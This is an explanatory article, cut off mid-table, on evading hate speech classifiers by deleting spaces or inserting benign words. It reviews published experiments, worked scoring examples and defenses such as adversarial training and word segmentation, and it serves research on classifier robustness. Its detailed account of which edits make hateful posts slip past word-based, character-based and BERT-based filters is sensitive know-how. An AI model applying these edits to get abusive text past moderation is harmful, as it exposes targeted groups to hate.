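# Word boundary removal and benign word insertion against hate speech detectors

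## What a hate speech classifier reads, and what counts as evading it

Word boundary removal and benign word insertion are two ways of altering a hateful message so that an automatic filter lets it through while people still understand it. Word boundary removal deletes some or all of the spaces, which turns "I hate you" into "Ihateyou". Benign word insertion adds harmless words, such as "love", to the message. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) tested both edits on seven hate speech models from earlier research and found all of them vulnerable, though to different degrees.

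The models are classifiers, which assign a text to a class, such as hateful or ordinary, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Such small edits matter because of what goes into the score.

### Labels, and the line between hateful and offensive

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes supervised learning as the most common way to build such a model. People label a collection of texts, and an algorithm works out which properties of a text go with which label. Hardly anyone writes the rules by hand.

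The definition of hate speech therefore comes entirely from the labels, and people do not agree on them. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked at least ten crowd workers whether each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. The answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This score is about normal for crowdsourced work on toxic comments.

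Hate speech is even harder to define, because much rude language is not hateful. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, counted as hate speech only language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. This definition excludes swearing among friends and quoted rap lyrics. They collected tweets containing terms from a public lexicon of hate speech, and three or more coders labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Of 24,802 tweets, a majority of coders labelled 76% offensive and 5% hate speech. Coders unanimously labelled 1.3% hate speech.

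Other researchers defined hate speech differently. In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) labelled more than 16,000 tweets using criteria based on critical race theory, and noted that definitions of hate speech vary markedly between social media services. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) still starts from the observation that what counts as hate speech depends on context and on who is judging.

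### From a text to a score

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier in this story. Each feature of the text has a weight, positive if it counts as evidence for the hateful class and negative if it counts against. The model multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. The classifier labels the text hateful if p is above 0.5, or equivalently, if z is above 0.

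Here is a toy version with invented weights. Each feature is a single word, and its value is the number of times that word occurs.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| bias (always added once) | −1.0 |
| "hate" | +3.0 |
| "you" | +0.4 |
| "I" | 0 |
| "love" | −2.0 |
| unknown token | −0.2 |

"I hate you" scores −1.0 + 0 + 3.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, a probability of 0.92, so the toy classifier flags it. "I love you" scores −2.6, a probability of 0.07. A word-based model's vocabulary is fixed once training ends, and the model maps every word outside it to a single placeholder, the unknown token. The toy's vocabulary lacks "turnips", so "I hate turnips" becomes "I", "hate" and one unknown token. It scores 1.8, a probability of 0.86, so the toy flags this harmless sentence too.

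A probability of 0.92 can mean different things depending on the training labels. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that a model trained on majority votes predicts the chance that most annotators would call the comment an attack, while a model trained on the split of votes predicts the fraction who would. Neither number measures how vicious the comment is. The threshold is also a choice, and a lower one catches more hateful texts but raises more false alarms.

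### Words, characters and vectors

The toy classifier ignores word order. Real models capture some word order with n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring units. With word n-grams of length one to three, "I hate you" gives three single words, two pairs ("I hate", "hate you") and one triple.

Character n-grams do the same with letters. A model can extract "ha", "at", "te", "hat", "ate" and the whole word from "hate". Spaces count as characters, so it can also extract "hate" with a space before or after it. If someone types "hatte", a word-based model treats it as an unknown token, but a character-based model still finds "ha", "at", "te" and "hat".

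This tolerance probably explains why Wulczyn and colleagues' character models beat their word models in every comparison. For logistic regression on majority labels, switching from words to characters raised the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random attack above a random harmless comment) from 94.6% to 96.2%. In *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, Mehdad and Tetreault (2016) also found that character features detected abusive comments better than earlier methods.

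Neural networks mostly start from word embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents one word. Training tends to give similar lists to words with similar uses. The network takes in these lists in order, so in principle it can learn to treat "hate you" differently from "hate traffic". Each word still needs its own embedding, and words without one become the unknown token. Many newer models avoid this by splitting rare words into pieces with a subword tokenizer.

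### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, is a poor measure when one class is rare. In *Hate Speech Detection*, a master's thesis from the same project as the "love" paper, Pajola (2018) calculated that a model labeling all of Davidson's tweets non-hateful would be 94% accurate but detect no hate speech.

Researchers therefore also report precision (P), the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall (R), the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. Davidson and colleagues' best model had an F1 of 0.90 over all three classes together, but on hate speech alone its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. Macro F1 averages the F1 of each class with equal weight, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

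Precision also depends on how common hate is in the test data. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, Wulczyn and colleagues found attacks in 0.9%. When they added comments by users blocked for personal attacks, the share rose to 11.7%. The same classifier would have lower precision on the random sample than on the combined data.

### What an evasion attack may change

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes an attack as evasion when the attacker changes the input to a trained model, and as poisoning when the attacker tampers with the model or its training data. NIST also sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere between.

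Gröndahl and colleagues assume an attacker close to the black-box end, who writes the message and can change any of it but cannot see the model's parameters. Only one of their attacks also requires the attacker to know, or guess correctly, which words are common in the non-hateful part of the training data.

To count as evasion, an altered post must also still get its message across to readers. Without this condition, a blank post would qualify. Gröndahl and colleagues ask only that the meaning survives, and they accept that the reader may have to make an effort. The usual standard in image recognition, that people do not notice the change, cannot apply here because anyone can see that a sentence has lost its spaces. Gröndahl and colleagues did not test readability on human subjects. They support it with argument and with earlier psychological work on jumbled letters and on digits in place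 of letters. Their results therefore measure only how the classifiers handled the altered texts, and readability remains an assumption. That assumption is safe for "Ihateyou" but less obviously so for a long paragraph.

### The 2018 experiments

The study covered seven combinations of model and dataset, all rebuilt from earlier papers. Two are character-based and five word-based.

| Dataset | Hateful class | Other texts | Models tested |
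|---|---|---|---|
| W (Wikipedia comments) | 13,590 personal attacks | 102,274 ordinary | character logistic regression; character MLP |
| T1 (Twitter) | 1,430 hate speech | 19,190 offensive; 4,163 neither | word logistic regression, three classes |
| T1* (same tweets as T1) | 1,430 hate speech | 23,353 offensive or neither | CNN+GRU |
| T2 (Twitter) | 5,013 racist or sexist | 10,796 ordinary | CNN+GRU; LSTM |
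| T3 (Twitter, on Muslims and refugees) | 414 hateful | 2,021 ordinary | CNN+GRU |

Dataset W comes from Wulczyn and colleagues, T1 from Davidson and colleagues, and T2 from Waseem and Hovy. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain neural network, here given the same character n-grams as the logistic regression. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words. The CNN+GRU first finds patterns in neighbouring words, then passes them to a lighter kind of recurrent network. All the models convert text to lower case and drop punctuation. Gröndahl and colleagues could not reproduce the large gain that the LSTM detector's creators had reported from an extra decision-tree stage, so they tested the LSTM alone.

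They ran six automatic attacks against each of the seven classifiers. Two misspelled words, one by swapping letters and one by replacing letters with digits. Two changed word boundaries, one by inserting spaces and one by removing them. The last two appended between 10 and 50 words, one using common English words and one using words from the training set's non-hateful class.

"All You Need is 'Love': Evading Hate Speech Detection" altered only the hateful texts in each test set and reported F1 for the hateful class. Since the ordinary texts stay the same, the number of false alarms cannot change, and any drop in F1 comes from hateful texts the model no longer flags. Suppose a test set has 100 hateful texts, and a model flags 80 of them along with 20 ordinary texts. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. If an edit reduces the number of hateful texts flagged from 80 to 20, recall falls to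 0.20, precision to 0.50 and F1 to 0.29.

Before any attacks, the group compared the models on unaltered text. They retrained the four two-class designs on each of the four two-class datasets, and the choice of design made little difference. Macro F1 ranged from 0.85 to 0.87 on W, from 0.63 to 0.70 on T1*, from 0.78 to 0.83 on T2 and from 0.79 to 0.85 on T3. Logistic regression over character n-grams did about as well as the neural networks. The group then tested each model, as trained on its original dataset, on the other datasets.

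| Tested on | Character logistic regression (W) | Character MLP (W) | CNN+GRU (T1*) | CNN+GRU (T2) | CNN+GRU (T3) | LSTM (T2) | Always guessing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | **0.86** | **0.86** | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| T1* | 0.37 | 0.38 | **0.70** | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| T2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | **0.83** | 0.50 | **0.78** | 0.41 |
| T3 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.44 | **0.81** | 0.47 | 0.45 |

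The brackets give each model's training data, and bold marks its score on that dataset. The last column, taken from Pajola, gives the score for guessing. Of the eighteen scores on datasets the model was not trained on, twelve are below the guessing score in their row, and none is above 0.51. The lowest, 0.11 on W, is about what a model would get by calling every comment an attack.

Transfer has improved since then but is still unreliable. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites losses of 2 to 30 points of macro F1 across four English datasets. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that larger models transferred better. *PersonaHate* (2026) still lists poor transfer as a common failure, though its own best models, trained on synthetic text, score above 70% F1 on three of four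 benchmarks.

Part of the trouble in 2018 was vocabulary. When Pajola compared the datasets' word lists, about half of the distinct words were missing even in the best case. Most of those words were rare, but rare words may be the ones that mark a text as hateful. The labels also caused trouble. Gröndahl and colleagues tested five of the two-class models on T1's tweets that were offensive but not hateful, and four of the models put most of these tweets in the hateful class. The exception, the CNN+GRU trained on T3, got 89% right because its small vocabulary lacked, on average, over 40% of the words in each tweet, and it had learned in training to associate the unknown token with ordinary text.

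Because the models scored about equally on their home data, Gröndahl and colleagues suspected that all of them, including the recurrent networks, had learned something close to simple n-grams and little about how words relate. This is plausible, but similar scores are weak evidence for it, since two models can reach the same score with different mistakes, and noisy labels put a similar ceiling on every model's score. Pajola found more direct evidence for the two character models, which gave the same answer on 98.85% of W's test comments, though some of that agreement was to be expected because they share input features. If the suspicion is right for the other models, they should fail when an edit destroys the n-grams they rely on, even if the sentence is still clear to a reader.

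## Deleting spaces: word-based and character-based models

Deleting the spaces tests this suspicion directly, because it leaves every letter of the message in order. People can work out where the spaces belong with a little effort, but a word-based model cannot, because it uses the spaces to find the words.

### One unknown token in place of a message

The toy classifier gives "I hate you" a score of 2.4 because it can split the text at its two spaces and look up each word. "Ihateyou" has no spaces to split at, so the whole message counts as one word, which is missing from the vocabulary and becomes the unknown token:

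z = −1.0 + (−0.2) = −1.2

The probability falls from 0.92 to 0.23, and the toy no longer flags the message.

"Iloveyou" and "Ihateturnips" also score −1.2, as would a whole paragraph with its spaces deleted, because the score now depends only on the bias and the weight of the unknown token. If that weight were +1.5 instead of −0.2, every joined text would score 0.5 and the toy model would flag it. Deleting spaces therefore evades detection only when the model classifies a lone unknown token as ordinary. This is a likely default, since hateful texts were the minority in every dataset of the 2018 study, and a model with no other information tends to predict the more common class.

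Deleting a single space can be enough to evade detection, but only if the space is next to the word that carries the evidence. "I hateyou" still contains the word "I", but "hateyou" is unknown, so the score is again −1.2. "Ihate you" keeps "you" and scores −0.8, a probability of 0.31.

Neural networks have the same problem because they also begin by looking up words. An LSTM could learn how "hate" and "you" work together, but without the spaces it receives one embedding instead of three and has no earlier words to remember. Khieu (2019) rebuilt the 2018 experiments in *TSAR*, a master's project at San José State University, and found that the CNN+GRU received an embedding matrix of all zeros after the spaces were deleted.

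Something similar may have happened in Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity between 0 and 1. Pajola sent it nine insulting sentences, which originally scored between 0.88 and 0.99. Without spaces, six of them scored exactly 0.51, and the other three scored 0.39, 0.46 and 0.56. Perspective would give different sentences the same score if it reduced each to a single unknown token. Pajola does not offer this explanation, and it fits the other three scores less well.

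Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, ran a larger test, apparently in 2019, judging by their references. They deleted the spaces from 20,705 tweets, and 79.8% of the tweets dropped out of the range they called toxic, a Perspective score above 0.66. This measure counts a fall from 0.95 to 0.51 as a success, so the figure overstates how many tweets came to look harmless.

Kahu and Ahuja also tested HateSonar, an open-source package built on Davidson and colleagues' word-based model. Only 48.3% of tweets were no longer classified as toxic, a category that included both "hate speech" and "offensive". Most of the model's training tweets were offensive, so its default label may not have been the harmless one.

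### What a character model keeps

A character-based model uses character n-grams rather than words, so joining the words cannot turn the message into a single unknown word. But the model loses every n-gram that contained a space. The table shows this for trigrams (n-grams of three characters), with ␣ standing for a space.

| Text | Trigrams of "i hate you" that it contains | Number |
|---|---|---|
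| "i hate you" | i␣h, ␣ha, hat, ate, te␣, e␣y, ␣yo, you | 8 |
| "ihateyou" | hat, ate, you | 3 |
| "i hat e you" | i␣h, ␣ha, hat, e␣y, ␣yo, you | 6 |

Joining the words also creates the trigrams "iha", "tey" and "eyo", which the original lacked. They probably carry little weight, because ordinary English text seldom contains them.

The two character models in the 2018 study used n-grams of one to five characters. "I hate you" contains 40 of these, counting repeats, and 17 remain after the spaces are deleted. These include all the single letters and the four-letter run "hate", but none of the five-character n-grams, such as "hate" with a space before or after it.

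The letters "hate" also occur in "whatever", so a model cannot give that n-gram a large positive weight without raising the score of every comment that contains "whatever". The n-gram with a space before "hate" does not occur in "whatever". Training should therefore put much of the weight on n-grams that mark the start or end of a word, and joining words removes these n-grams.

### The 2018 results

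Gröndahl and colleagues deleted every space from the hateful texts in each test set. In a separate attack, they inserted a space before a randomly chosen letter in each content word, so that "hate" might become "hat e". The table gives F1 for the hateful class.

| Model and training data | Unaltered | Spaces inserted | Spaces deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression (W) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
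| Character MLP (W) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| CNN+GRU (T1*) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU (T2) | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU (T3) | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| LSTM (T2) | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Word logistic regression (T1) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

All five word-based models had F1 scores of 0.00 or 0.01, which means that they flagged practically none of the hateful texts. The networks did no better than the word-based logistic regression, as one would expect if the damage happens at the lookup, before the architecture can matter.

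Gröndahl and colleagues had predicted that the character models would lose little, but F1 dropped by about 0.2. If precision and recall both started at 0.75, a fall in F1 to 0.54 means the model flags about 46 of every 100 hateful texts instead of 75.

Inserting spaces did less harm to the word-based models because it left part of the message readable. The program split only content words, so words such as "I" and "you" stayed whole. In the toy classifier, "I hat e you" becomes "I", two unknown tokens and "you", and scores −1.0. The message still evades detection, but in a longer text some evidence may survive. The damage varied a good deal with the training data. The CNN+GRU kept an F1 of 0.43 when trained on T2 but only 0.08 when trained on T3, where it had learned to associate the unknown token with ordinary text. Splitting words fills a message with unknown tokens, so a model with that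 association should be affected most.

Inserting spaces did not reduce the performance of character models at all. Part of the reason is that one inserted space destroys only two of the eight trigrams in the trigram table, while joining destroys five. The kind of n-gram also matters, because an inserted space breaks up the inside of a word but leaves its first and last letters next to a space. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that n-grams at word boundaries may be especially useful for classification. They did not test this by removing only those n-grams, but the contrast between the two attacks supports it.

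### Training on altered text

The obvious fix is adversarial training. Gröndahl and colleagues added a correctly labeled, altered copy of every training text, hateful or ordinary, and retrained the models on the doubled set.

Training on joined copies of messages did not help word-based models detect hate speech with deleted spaces, and their F1 stayed between 0.00 and 0.02. A joined copy of "I hate you" teaches the model one new word, "ihateyou", which helps only if someone later posts exactly the same message; "ihateyouall" is still unknown. No realistic amount of training data could cover all the joined messages that people might write. The character models recovered completely, to F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.76, because joined texts share most of their short n-grams with one another.

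Inserting a space can split a word of n letters in n − 1 ways, so a sentence of ten four-letter words has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions with every word split in two. Gröndahl and colleagues expected this large number of versions to limit adversarial training, yet the training brought the word-based models back to within 0.06 to 0.10 of their original scores. This is probably because a word-based model does not need to learn whole sentences. "Hate" yields only six fragments ("h", "ate", "ha", "te", "hat" and "e"), and a few altered copies of the training data will contain most of the fragments of common words.

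The same training slightly lowered the character models' score on texts with inserted spaces, from 0.75 before any repair to 0.71.

### Training without spaces

A simpler defense for a character model is to delete all spaces from the training texts and from every text it later classifies. Adding or removing spaces then has no effect, because "I hate you", "Ihateyou" and "I hat e you" all become "ihateyou" before the model reads them. This is guaranteed for any mixture of added and deleted spaces, but the defense doesn't protect against other changes, such as misspellings.

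The drawback is that the model can no longer use spaces as evidence. In the 2018 study, this lowered F1 only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.74 for the logistic regression and to 0.72 for the MLP.

These figures also help to explain why the attack works. A character model trained on normal text had an F1 of 0.54 or 0.56 when the spaces were removed from the hateful texts, while the same kind of model trained without spaces scored above 0.7 on those texts. The joined messages evidently still contained most of the information needed to recognise them, but the first model relied on n-grams that were no longer there.

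Khieu found a larger loss in performance. The same repair gave F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.65, about 0.1 below the 0.76 and 0.74 for the unaltered originals. Khieu does not discuss the discrepancy, which could come from differences in how the two studies built and trained their models. The guarantee holds either way, but the size of the reduction in F1 is less certain than the 2018 figures suggest.

### Putting the spaces back

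Gröndahl and colleagues wrote that word-based models had no comparable repair, but one may follow from their own argument for the attack. They argued that joined English remains understandable because changing only the spacing of a sentence rarely produces a different grammatical sentence. If a joined message usually has only one sensible reading, a program may be able to find it.

This task is called word segmentation, and it is much older than research on hate speech. Chinese is written without spaces between words, and hashtags, web addresses and badly scanned documents pose the same problem in English.

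Kahu and Ahuja proposed but did not test a basic version, in which a program checks whether the string can be split entirely into dictionary words. They noted that several splits may pass. For example, if the dictionary lists single letters, both "i hate you" and "i hat e you" pass.

A better method chooses the most probable split. The program takes the probability of each word from its frequency in a large body of text and multiplies the probabilities together. Suppose the frequencies are as follows (the numbers are invented):

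| Word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "i" | 0.02 |
| "you" | 0.01 |
| "hate" | 0.0002 |
| "e" | 0.0001 |
| "hat" | 0.00003 |

"I hate you" then has a probability of 0.02 × 0.0002 × 0.01 = 4 × 10⁻⁸. "I hat e you" has 0.02 × 0.00003 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 6 × 10⁻¹³, which is over 60,000 times smaller. Each extra word multiplies in another small number, so splits into a few common words tend to score higher than splits into many fragments. In practice, programs add logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking and avoids extremely small numbers. *Towards Deep Semantic Analysis Of Hashtags* (2015) defines the score of a split as the sum of the logarithms of its word probabilities.

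The program cannot simply try every split. Maddela, Xu and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2019) point out in *Multi-task Pairwise Neural Ranking for Hashtag Segmentation* that a string of r characters has 2^(r−1) possible splits, because each of the r − 1 gaps between characters may or may not hold a space. The eight-letter string "ihateyou" has 128 possible splits, and a 50-letter string has about 560 trillion.

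Dynamic programming avoids this search by working from left to right and storing only the best split of each beginning. For the beginning "ihate", the program compares "i hate" (4 × 10⁻⁶) with "i hat e" (6 × 10⁻¹¹) and the other possibilities. It keeps "i hate" and discards "i hat e", because whatever follows would multiply both by the same amount. It then adds "you" to complete the split. A string of 50 letters contains only 1,275 possible words to look up.

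Better versions also use the frequencies of word pairs, which help with ambiguous strings such as "nowhere". The word counts are easy to get. In *Natural Language Corpus Data*, Norvig published a short program and counts for the third of a million most frequent words in a huge collection of web text. The free library WordSegment builds on both.

### Khieu's test of segmentation

Khieu placed a segmenter in front of the seven combinations of model and dataset from the 2018 study to restore the spaces in joined text before classification. The classifiers needed no retraining. *No "Love" Lost* (Moh, Moh and Khieu, 2020) is a short version of the work, which also covers other attacks, including the insertion of "love".

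| Model and training data | Spaces deleted | After segmentation | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression (W) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Character MLP (W) | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| CNN+GRU (T1*) | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| CNN+GRU (T2) | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| CNN+GRU (T3) | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| LSTM (T2) | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Word logistic regression (T1) | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

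The word-based models' scores rose from practically zero to between 0.40 and 0.68, which is 0.03 to 0.10 below their scores on unaltered text. These scores are almost certainly F1 for the hateful class, as in the 2018 study, although Khieu calls them macro F1. A macro F1 of 0.00 would mean that the model also got every ordinary text wrong.

The scores for unaltered and joined texts are not an independent replication of that study, although they resemble its results. Gröndahl and colleagues had not made their attack code public, for ethical reasons, so Khieu recreated the attacks and chose the settings whose results came closest to the published ones. This matters less for deleted spaces than for attacks with random elements, because a program that deletes every space leaves almost nothing to adjust. The recovery after segmentation is new evidence, because the 2018 study had no such figures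 to match.

Khieu also tried several segmenters, found that their results differed greatly because of natural typos in the data, and kept the best one, SymSpell. Choosing a tool by its results on the same test tends to overstate its performance somewhat. SymSpell corrects spelling while it inserts spaces, so it can still split text correctly when a word is misspelled. The spelling correction may also explain why the character models gained so little, though Khieu did not examine this possibility. Those models had learned from uncorrected comments, and the repaired texts had their spelling changed as well as their spaces restored.

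A real system would also have to decide which texts to repair. Khieu trained separate classifiers to recognise which attack, if any, had altered a text, and the best reached a macro F1 of 0.99. Detecting a text with no spaces at all hardly requires machine learning.

### Where segmentation goes wrong

Typos are one of the main difficulties in restoring deleted spaces. In *Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors*, Bast, Hertel and Mohamed (2020) misspelled about one word in ten in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, deleted all the spaces and measured how many sentences each method restored perfectly. WordSegment restored 32.0%, dynamic programming with word pairs 68.6%, and the group's best neural model 89.0%. Models trained only on correct spelling tended to break misspelled words into pieces, for example turning "unwnted" into "unw nted".

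These percentages understate how useful segmentation is for detecting hate speech, because one misplaced space makes the whole sentence count as wrong. Measured by individual spaces, WordSegment had an F1 of 91.1% and the best model 99.4%. A classifier can often still label a sentence correctly after a wrong split if the error does not fall on the words that carry the hateful meaning.

Segmenters may be most likely to fail on the words a hate speech detector needs. A segmenter based on word counts does best with common words, but insults are often slang, new coinages or deliberate respellings. Bast and colleagues found that even their best method had trouble with names, compounds such as "offseason" and foreign words. Errors on names matter because hate speech often includes the target's name.

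Results on hashtags show how much the source of a segmenter's word counts matters. Maddela and colleagues tested segmenters on 9,447 hashtags from Twitter. Dynamic programming with word frequencies from books split 68.4% correctly. An older method that used word sequences from 1.1 billion tweets got 90.1% right, and the group's own neural model got 92.4%. People would get an estimated 98.6%. The neural model's accuracy fell to 82.1% on hashtags of more than three words. Some hashtags, such as "#BTVSMB" (Social Media Breakfast in Burlington, Vermont), are hard for anyone who lacks the context. Others have two sensible readings, such as "#lionhead", which can mean a lion's head or a video game company.

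About half the hashtags in that collection are several words run together. A word-based classifier therefore loses parts of ordinary tweets even when nobody is trying to evade it, and segmentation can help with these tweets too. When Maddela and colleagues split the hashtags in 3,384 tweets, the average recall of a sentiment classifier rose from 62.3% to 64.3%.

A segmenter can also damage normal text. WordSegment ignores existing spaces, so it restored the same 32.0% of sentences even when nearly all the spaces were correct. Leaving those sentences unchanged would have got 86.9% of them right. The best model of Bast and colleagues takes existing spaces into account and changes them only when the evidence outweighs a penalty, and it got 98.3% of these sentences right. However, it is slow, taking about 2.6 seconds per thousand characters on the graphics processor they used.

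A word-based system can discard all spaces and segment every text afresh, both in training and in use. Its result then depends only on the letters, which is the same guarantee a character model gets from training without spaces. However, it will make segmentation errors in normal posts. A system that keeps existing spaces as word boundaries makes fewer such errors, but an attacker can influence its result by choosing which spaces to leave in.

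Developers still use repairs of this kind on newer classifiers that split words into pieces. *Baszta* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Polish that scored only 0.41 on hateful test sentences with inserted spaces. Its developers then added a step that repairs the spacing, along with lookalike letters and digits, before classification. They caution that their tests cover only the kinds of disguise they could generate themselves, not an attacker who adapts to the repair.

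## Deleting spaces: models that split words into pieces

A word-based model cannot interpret "ihateyou" because the string is not in its vocabulary. Subword tokenizers avoid this problem by splitting an unfamiliar string into smaller pieces that are in the vocabulary. Nearly all current language models use a subword tokenizer, and so do the hate speech classifiers built on them. Deleting spaces can still reduce these models' accuracy, because words that run together often split into different pieces than the same words written separately.

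### Where the pieces come from

A learning algorithm builds a tokenizer's vocabulary by finding strings that occur often in a large body of text and keeping a fixed number of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Common words get their own token, and rarer words are split into pieces that also appear in other words.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the three most common tokenization algorithms. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. WordPiece also merges pieces, but chooses the merges that make the training text most probable. Unigram starts with a huge set of candidate pieces and removes the least useful ones. Many tokenizers also include all 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so that they can represent any string.

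Splitting words into pieces helps with misspellings. The tokenizer of multilingual BERT, a version of Google's BERT language model trained on many languages, splits the typo "doctro" into "doc" and "##tro", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. A word-based model would receive only the token that stands for any unknown word.

Subword tokenization should also help with joined words. The word-based toy model could not distinguish "Ihateyou" from "Iloveyou", but a subword tokenizer turns them into different sequences, which a model can at least learn to tell apart.

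### How a tokenizer splits "ihateyou"

Suppose a tokenizer has this small vocabulary:

| Position | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Start of a word | "i", "ih", "we", "hate", "you", and every single letter |
| Inside a word | "##ate", "##hate", "##you", "##all", and every single letter |

BERT's tokenizer is greedy. It takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the string, repeats this on the remainder, and never goes back. In "ihateyou" the first piece is "ih", since the vocabulary has no "iha". The remaining "ateyou" is split into "##ate" and "##you". The vocabulary contains both "hate" and "##hate", but the tokenizer can use neither because the "h" is already part of "ih".

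| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "i hate you" | "i", "hate", "you" |
| "i hateyou" | "i", "hate", "##you" |
| "ihate you" | "ih", "##ate", "you" |
| "ihateyou" | "ih", "##ate", "##you" |
| "ihateyouall" | "ih", "##ate", "##you", "##all" |
| "wehateyou" | "we", "##hate", "##you" |

Most tokenizers split text at its spaces before they do anything else, so in normal text a piece like "ih" cannot include the first letter of the next word. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that even a pair as common as "New York" therefore cannot become one token. Deleting a space removes that split, so a piece can include letters from both words.

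Whether deleting a space hides "hate" now depends on which space is deleted. In the word-based toy, deleting the space on either side hid the word. Here, "i hateyou" still contains the token "hate", because "hateyou" starts with that word, but "ihate you" does not.

If the toy classifier used these pieces, "ihateyou" would lose the +3.0 weight for "hate". With weights near zero for "ih", "##ate" and "##you", only the bias of −1.0 would remain, giving a probability of 0.27, and the classifier would let the message through.

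BERT is a transformer, a network in which each layer adjusts the numbers for every token according to the tokens around it, so it does more than add up weights. It can learn that "ih" followed by "##ate" means "I hate" if its training text contained enough examples.

Adversarial training has a better chance of working with subword models than with word-based models, which treat each joined message as a new word. A subword model trained on "ihateyou" learns about pieces that also appear in "ihateyouall". What it learns may not carry over to "wehateyou", where "hate" ends up in a different piece, so the model would need examples of the different ways a word can be split.

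### Choosing the most probable split

Unigram tokenizers avoid some of these accidents. They give each piece a probability and choose the split with the highest product, much as a word segmenter does when it restores missing spaces. Take these invented probabilities:

| Piece | Probability |
|---|---|
| "i" | 0.02 |
| "ih" | 0.000001 |
| "##hate" | 0.00001 |
| "##ate" | 0.0005 |
| "##you" | 0.0001 |

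The greedy split "ih", "##ate", "##you" has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The split "i", "##hate", "##you" has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, 400 times larger, so the tokenizer picks it and recovers the verb. This works only if the vocabulary includes "hate" as a piece that can occur inside a string, and rarer words, including many insults, are less likely to be included in that form.

Byte-pair encoding instead splits new text by repeating its merges in the order it learned them. Many tokenizers of this type store a space together with the word after it, so they may build the token for "hate" by joining a piece made of a space and "h" to the piece "ate". If the space is deleted, this merge is unavailable, and "hate" becomes a single token only if the tokenizer also learned to build it without the space.

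### The same letters, a different token

Even splitting the joined text in the right places does not fully restore the original input. "Hate" at the start of a word and "##hate" inside a string are separate vocabulary entries, each with its own embedding. Other tokenizers mark the start of a word instead of its continuation, with the same effect. Google's Gemma-2, for example, has several tokens for "hello", depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it.

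A classifier trained only on normally spaced messages may have a large weight for "hate" and none for "##hate". In the toy classifier, the correct split would then score −1.0, the same as the wrong one.

A pretrained network such as BERT has an advantage because it is trained on a large amount of general text before it is trained on labelled posts. Words also run together in general text, in names and web addresses, so the network's embedding for "##hate" may resemble the one for "hate". The similarity depends on how often the piece occurred, and for rare words the training text may contain few examples.

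### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) was an early measurement of how BERT classifiers cope with altered spacing. It is a suite of 3,728 short English test cases, each with a known label. It sorts these cases into 29 tests, each of a single ability, because the overall score from an ordinary test set can hide a weakness that affects only a few posts.

The group took 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. They kept those for which they could write clear examples. Of the 29 final tests, 18 contain hateful statements and 11 contain harmless statements that resemble hateful ones.

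Most cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and every other case from its template.

Two tests concern spacing, one with missing word boundaries (141 cases) and one with added spaces (173 cases). Both follow up on the attacks of Gröndahl and colleagues, and interviewees had raised the same problems. One interviewee mentioned hateful hashtags, which also run words together.

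HateCheck's missing-boundary test is much milder than the 2018 attack. It joins only one pair of words, which in the published example are the first two words of a four-word threat. The added-space test is harsher than its 2018 counterpart. It spells a word out letter by letter, as in "I h a t e you", while the 2018 version put one space into each content word.

### Results on the two spacing tests

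Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers, one trained on Davidson's tweet dataset and one on about 100,000 tweets collected by Founta and others. They also tested Perspective, using its score for attacks on a person's identity and a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of cases each model classified correctly, with five tests of plainly worded hate for comparison.

| Test | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
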